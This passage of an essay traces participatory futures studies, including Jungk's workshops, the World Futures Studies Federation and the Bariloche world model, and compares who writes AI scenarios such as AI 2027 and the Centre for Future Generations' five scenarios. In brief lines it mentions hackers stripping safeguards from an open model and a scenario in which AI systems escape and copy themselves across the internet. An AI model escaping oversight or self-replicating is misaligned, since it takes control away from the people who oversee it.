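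The order of the phases makes sense, because people start with what they know best and nobody can dismiss an odd idea before the group has heard it. But a workshop produces a plan rather than a forecast. It could help a hospital decide what it wants from AI, though patients would have no particular advantage in predicting when an AI will outperform the best programmers.

Arthur Waskow, of the left-wing Institute for Policy Studies in Washington, proposed a more confrontational approach, which he called democratic futurism. He thought people should imagine a future they wanted, start living part of it, and leave those in power to decide how to respond. The sit-ins against segregation were his model. The students who sat down at a whites-only lunch counter in Greensboro, North Carolina, in February 1960 acted as though it were already integrated, and the shop integrated it that July.

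The sit-ins are a favorable example, though. Many communes of the same period also tried to put part of the future they wanted into practice, and most of them closed.

### A federation for the whole world

Jungk and Johan Galtung also founded Mankind 2000, which led to the World Futures Studies Federation. In Bucharest in 1972, delegates agreed to set up the federation. They adopted its statutes at UNESCO's headquarters in Paris in 1973 and promised to promote critical thinking about the future "among all people".

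The membership did not match the promise. Andersson remarks that the federation saw the world mainly from a European and American perspective, and her figures support this. In 1980 it had 152 members from Europe, 71 from North America, 30 from Africa and 30 from Asia, so nearly four-fifths of these came from the two richest regions. UNESCO twice refused the federation's requests for its closest form of association because the federation did not represent the world well enough.

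Lack of money was partly to blame, since the federation relied on UNESCO for travel vouchers. But when Tanzania offered to host a conference in 1973, the scientific committee declined because it did not think an African country could organise one. People who had accused Hudson of ranking every country by its distance from America were making much the same judgement.

The federation did improve after Eleonora Masini, an Italian sociologist and peace activist, took over from Bertrand de Jouvenel in 1974. She steered it towards world development, and it held conferences in Cairo, Mexico City and Beijing. By the 1980s and 1990s, the concerns of women and minority groups had entered the field. But as more kinds of people took part, the field was losing interest in changing the world. According to Andersson, futures research turned from activism into paid advice during the 1970s.

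In the 1960s, Galtung and his colleagues tried to reach people outside the conferences by surveying young people in several countries about how they pictured the world in 2000. Galtung concluded that the young in the West were creating a new, cosmopolitan politics that clashed with their leaders' loyalty to the nation. He also hoped for this, and even with a survey he read his hopes into the answers.

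### A world model from Argentina

The Latin American world model is the best test of wider authorship, because its team used the same kind of tool as their opponents to answer a different question. In 1970 the Club of Rome met in Rio de Janeiro to discuss the computer model that led to *The Limits to Growth*. The Latin Americans there disagreed with the model's approach and decided to build their own at the Bariloche Foundation. Amílcar Herrera, an Argentine geologist, directed a team of eighteen that included specialists in health, food, housing and education. A Canadian government agency helped pay for the model.

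At the start of *Catastrophe or New Society?* (1976), Herrera, Scolnik and colleagues say that their model is "quite explicitly normative". They argue that every long-term forecast depends on values, so extending present trends is no more neutral than proposing a different society. The society they propose would be equal, broadly socialist and modest in its consumption. They used the model to find out whether poor regions had the means to achieve it.

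The program splits the economy into five sectors: food, housing, education, capital goods, and everything else. At each point in the run, it divides workers and capital among them to maximise life expectancy at birth. Most such models maximised economic output, but the team preferred life expectancy because it responds to nearly everything about how people live. Population growth also depends on living conditions in the model, so better housing and schooling lower the birth rate.

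If governments began the new policies by 1980, Latin America could meet everyone's basic needs by 1992 and Africa by 2008. The team then tested economic growth with no change in how income was divided. The poorest fifth would reach the same standard only when average income was several times higher, in 2043 in Latin America and 2046 in Africa. To meet the original dates without redistribution, poor regions would have needed to grow by about 10 to 12 per cent a year, but most had grown by 4 to 7 per cent in the 1960s.

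Herrera's team agreed with Kahn on a lot, including how to slow population growth, but disagreed about distribution. The team calculated that growth without redistribution, which had satisfied Kahn, would delay gains for the poor by about two generations. Setting the question in the South gave the team a different goal and an estimate of the delay from ignoring it, but not a different view of nature or technology.

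The model has a large gap because the team did not explain how any country would adopt the policies, arguing that social change is very hard to predict. Critics found the same fault in Kahn and Wiener, and *AI 2040* has a version of it. The team also did not distinguish between capitalist and socialist governments, because it assumed that all of them would be moving towards the new society from 1980. In March 1976 the army seized power in Argentina. No government carried out the programme, so nobody can say whether the dates were right.

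The model's influence is also hard to measure. Andersson calls it the most important rejection of *The Limits to Growth* and says its message was instrumental in the New International Economic Order, the United Nations' programme for fairer terms between rich and poor countries. But the General Assembly adopted that programme in May 1974, and the team did not present its preliminary results to an international meeting until October, so the model's early ideas may have influenced the programme but its results could not have. The model's connection with the International Labour Organization is clearer. The organization ran the model in Geneva in 1975 and made basic needs a theme of its World Employment Conference the following year.

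*Limits of development refuted from the South*, a history of the model's reception, describes wide circulation at first and "relative oblivion" soon afterwards. *Resignifying “the old” and reconfiguring “the new”*, an essay on Latin American political sociology, criticizes the tendency to remember the model only as the ideological counterpart of *The Limits to Growth*. The modellers had set their own question, but readers kept treating their work as a reply to that book.

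### Who writes scenarios in computing research

Many computer scientists have recently taken up scenarios, often to involve the public. In *Scenarios in Computing Research* (2025), Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues searched the main digital library of computing for papers published between January 2015 and January 2025. From 555 records, they kept 59 full papers that used scenarios to explore the future of a new technology. Forty of these appeared from 2022 to 2024, and 21 were mainly about AI.

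People without professional training in the technology or its field wrote the scenarios by themselves in 20 per cent of the studies, and with experts in another 27 per cent. In a further 17 per cent, experts wrote the scenarios and non-experts evaluated them. The Commission on the Year 2000 did not have non-experts write or evaluate scenarios. But participants' power in the studies varied a great deal.

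| Level of participation | What participants could do | Studies |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing; the researchers wrote and judged the scenarios | 3 |
| Consult | Rank, rate or comment | 21 |
| Include | Change scenarios that the researchers had drafted | 13 |
| Collaborate | Help to create scenarios, with less authority than the researchers | 17 |
| Own | Run the process and decide the outcome | 5 |

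Experts wrote the scenarios in 19 of the 21 studies at the "consult" level. Non-experts wrote all the scenarios in the five studies at the top level. In one of these, ovaHimba communities in Namibia and Angola walked through their surroundings and discussed what technology they would like there. Another involved young Black adults in the United States, and a third involved working-class people in Detroit.

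The figures cover who took part but not whether the scenarios were any better. Barnett and colleagues cite arguments that wider participation makes scenarios more realistic, but they did not test this. Most of the studies could not have tested it either, because they collected people's needs and values rather than making predictions. Many concern smaller matters than superintelligence, such as voice assistants that give health advice, smart locks in social housing, or gadgets for communicating with pets. The sample also leaves out sociology, law and futures studies, where participation may be more common.

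In two of the 59 studies, a language model wrote the scenarios for non-experts to react to. This makes it easy to produce many versions of a story, but the model learned from what other people had already written, so it cannot replace tenants or nurses as authors.

### Five European scenarios

The Centre for Future Generations published its five AI scenarios in July 2025, three months after *AI 2027*. It started with 25 factors that might shape the future of AI and cut them to nine, including whether AI can automate its own research, whether the United States has only a narrow lead over China, and whether at least twenty countries agree on a binding limit. Each of the nine could be true or false, which gives 512 combinations. The team discarded those that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to policy and grouped the rest into about ten stories.

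About twenty outside experts then commented. The Centre for Future Generations chose them from universities, charities and governments, and deliberately invited nobody working in the industry. The group still included Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of *AI 2027*. Nearly all of them worked on AI policy or forecasting, and the team conceded that some perspectives might be missing.

| | *AI 2027* | Centre for Future Generations |
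|---|---|---|
| Authors | Five writers, mostly from AI safety and forecasting | Think-tank staff, some with experience of EU foresight |
| Method | One story, month by month, with a fork | Nine yes-or-no factors, sorted into five stories with two endings each |
| Probabilities | The story follows the path its authors thought most likely | None, on purpose |
| Countries that act | The United States and China | Also the EU and its member states, NATO allies and, in one ending, an invader of Taiwan |
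| Public reaction | Protests and polls, which help to decide one vote | Protests followed by new laws, in the ending described below |

Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* gives Europe an active part in its first scenario, "Plateau", where progress slows because developers run out of good training data. Member states invest billions, and one country's leading company almost catches up with the Americans and the Chinese. In the ending "Decentralised mayhem", hackers strip the safeguards from a powerful model that anyone can download. Cyberattacks follow, people protest in several capitals, and the United States, the EU and China all ban the open publication of very large models. The EU turns its cybersecurity agency into a police force. African, Indian and Latin American governments make no decisions in either ending.

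In Plateau, technical progress flattens in late 2026, when in reality it was speeding up. This does not discredit the set of scenarios, because the authors attached no probabilities to them and the other four include some with faster progress.

The method handles society less well than the stories do. The original 25 factors included "public backlash", defined as more than 70 per cent of Americans, Europeans and Chinese wanting to stop AI progress, and a rise of at least five percentage points in American unemployment. The team cut the first because it mainly affects other factors, such as the chance of a treaty, and the second because it mainly follows from how capable AI becomes. Cutting factors for these reasons excludes anything that is both a cause and an effect, as most social movements are.

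The team also left out likely outcomes when it selected scenarios for relevance. It did not write a story in which powerful open models cause no large-scale harm, "not because it is unlikely", but because misuse matters more to policymakers. A reader who treated the ten endings as a fair sample of possible futures would therefore worry too much about open models.

The experts' comments did lead to one important plot change: the "Arms Race" scenario can now end in a long standoff between several powers as well as in open conflict. The team had assumed that a state-backed arms race would lead to open conflict, but some reviewers thought a standoff was just as plausible.

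### Alternatives to *AI 2027*

Most of the people who have answered the call for rival scenarios already wrote about AI. For example, Alvin Ånestrand's *The Rogue Replication Timeline* (2025) branches off from *AI 2027* in mid-2026 and has AI systems escape and copy themselves across the internet. It changes what the AIs do more than it changes who gets to respond.

Non-experts have mostly written about technology they already use. In a study that Barnett's team includes, Kimon Kieslich, Natali Helberger and Nicholas Diakopoulos asked about a hundred Americans to write short stories about personal chatbots and explain which of their values were at stake. Their answers show what people care about, but the stories are too short to trace how one event leads to another.

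No AI scenario by authors in Africa, India or Latin America has yet drawn attention comparable to *AI 2027*'s. Herrera's project suggests some of the reasons. It needed eighteen people, several years, a computer and a foreign grant, and its authors still struggled to hold attention. Computers are now cheap, but specialists' time is still expensive, and the readers that AI scenario writers most want are in Washington.

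### Bland books and vivid stories

Heilbroner gave the best account of what a work loses when it has many authors. In The New York Review of Books he called the Commission's volume "curiously bland, inconclusive, unimpressive". He liked several of the papers, but they pointed in different directions, and the transcripts of the working sessions read like disjointed conversation. He thought the Commission had gained expertise but suffered "a telling loss of impact". He could not remember any collective intellectual work that had made a deep impression on him, and he wished that one person, preferably Daniel Bell, had combined the papers into a single view.

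*The Limits to Growth* is a counterexample, because a team produced it and millions of people bought it. But Donella Meadows, one of its four named authors, did most of the writing, and the book has one argument that readers can repeat in a sentence. *AI 2027* also had many contributors, but one person wrote the final text. Heilbroner's complaint is therefore about how many people write the final text, not how many contribute.

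A single story also has a drawback, since readers remember one future and forget the others. The Centre for Future Generations stopped at about ten endings to avoid overwhelming its readers, which meant dropping some finer distinctions. Ten endings are still much harder to remember than two. Nobody has published a comparison of what readers of the two texts remember or did next.

More outsiders can also make a forecast less accurate. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with AI specialists and with generalists who had excellent records of forecasting political and economic questions. The generalists gave AI about a 2 per cent chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the specialists gave it about 9 per cent. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Both groups were far too sceptical, the generalists more so.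 Tax lawyers and union officials can still help by predicting what courts and unions will do, predictions that the AI scenarios lack, without being asked when superintelligence will arrive.

### What a small technical team can do

A team of five with a few months and little money can't imitate the Bariloche Foundation, but it can still do the following, roughly in this order.

1. **Let an outsider choose a question.** This addresses the habit of measuring every country by its distance from the leader. Someone in Nairobi might ask how soon AI could give every clinic a good diagnostician, and what would prevent it. The Latin American model is good evidence that a new question changes the answer, but it is one case, and nobody knows whether its dates were right.

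2. **Hold a future workshop before fixing the plot.** Invite people whose work or town the story will change, and keep Jungk's three phases. The fault here is the missing social response: how people would organise, sue or refuse. In one of the studies that Barnett and colleagues reviewed, social housing tenants reworked the researchers' imagined future to fit their own homes, so participants can change a story. No study has shown that such changes make it more accurate.

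3. **Pay someone to write each government's reply.** Wherever the plot needs a country's consent, a person who knows that government should draft its answer, including the reasons it might refuse. In *AI 2040* this would mean Taiwan first. The second ending of the European "Arms Race" scenario shows that specialists can alter a plot when the team asks early enough.

4. **Collect technical forecasts separately, then grade them.** Ask several specialists for dates before showing them the team's own, and publish the results each year. This guards against trusting that inventions will arrive on time, or that they will arrive late. Averaging independent forecasts usually beats relying on one forecaster for questions that resolve within a year or so. The evidence for longer periods is thin, and the 2022 tournament shows that a whole group can be wrong in the same direction. Grading at least let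 the *AI 2027* authors correct themselves in public.

5. **State the goal on the first page.** Herrera's team did this in 1976, and *AI 2040* does it too. Whether readers then allow for the writers' hopes is unknown, and a team could find out cheaply by giving half its test readers a version without the statement.

6. **Give one person the final draft and print the objections.** One writer prevents the blandness that Heilbroner disliked, but can also smooth over a disagreement that readers ought to know about. A short appendix in the objectors' own words would preserve it. The evidence for the single writer is a handful of successful books, and there is none yet for the appendix. It would cost a few pages.
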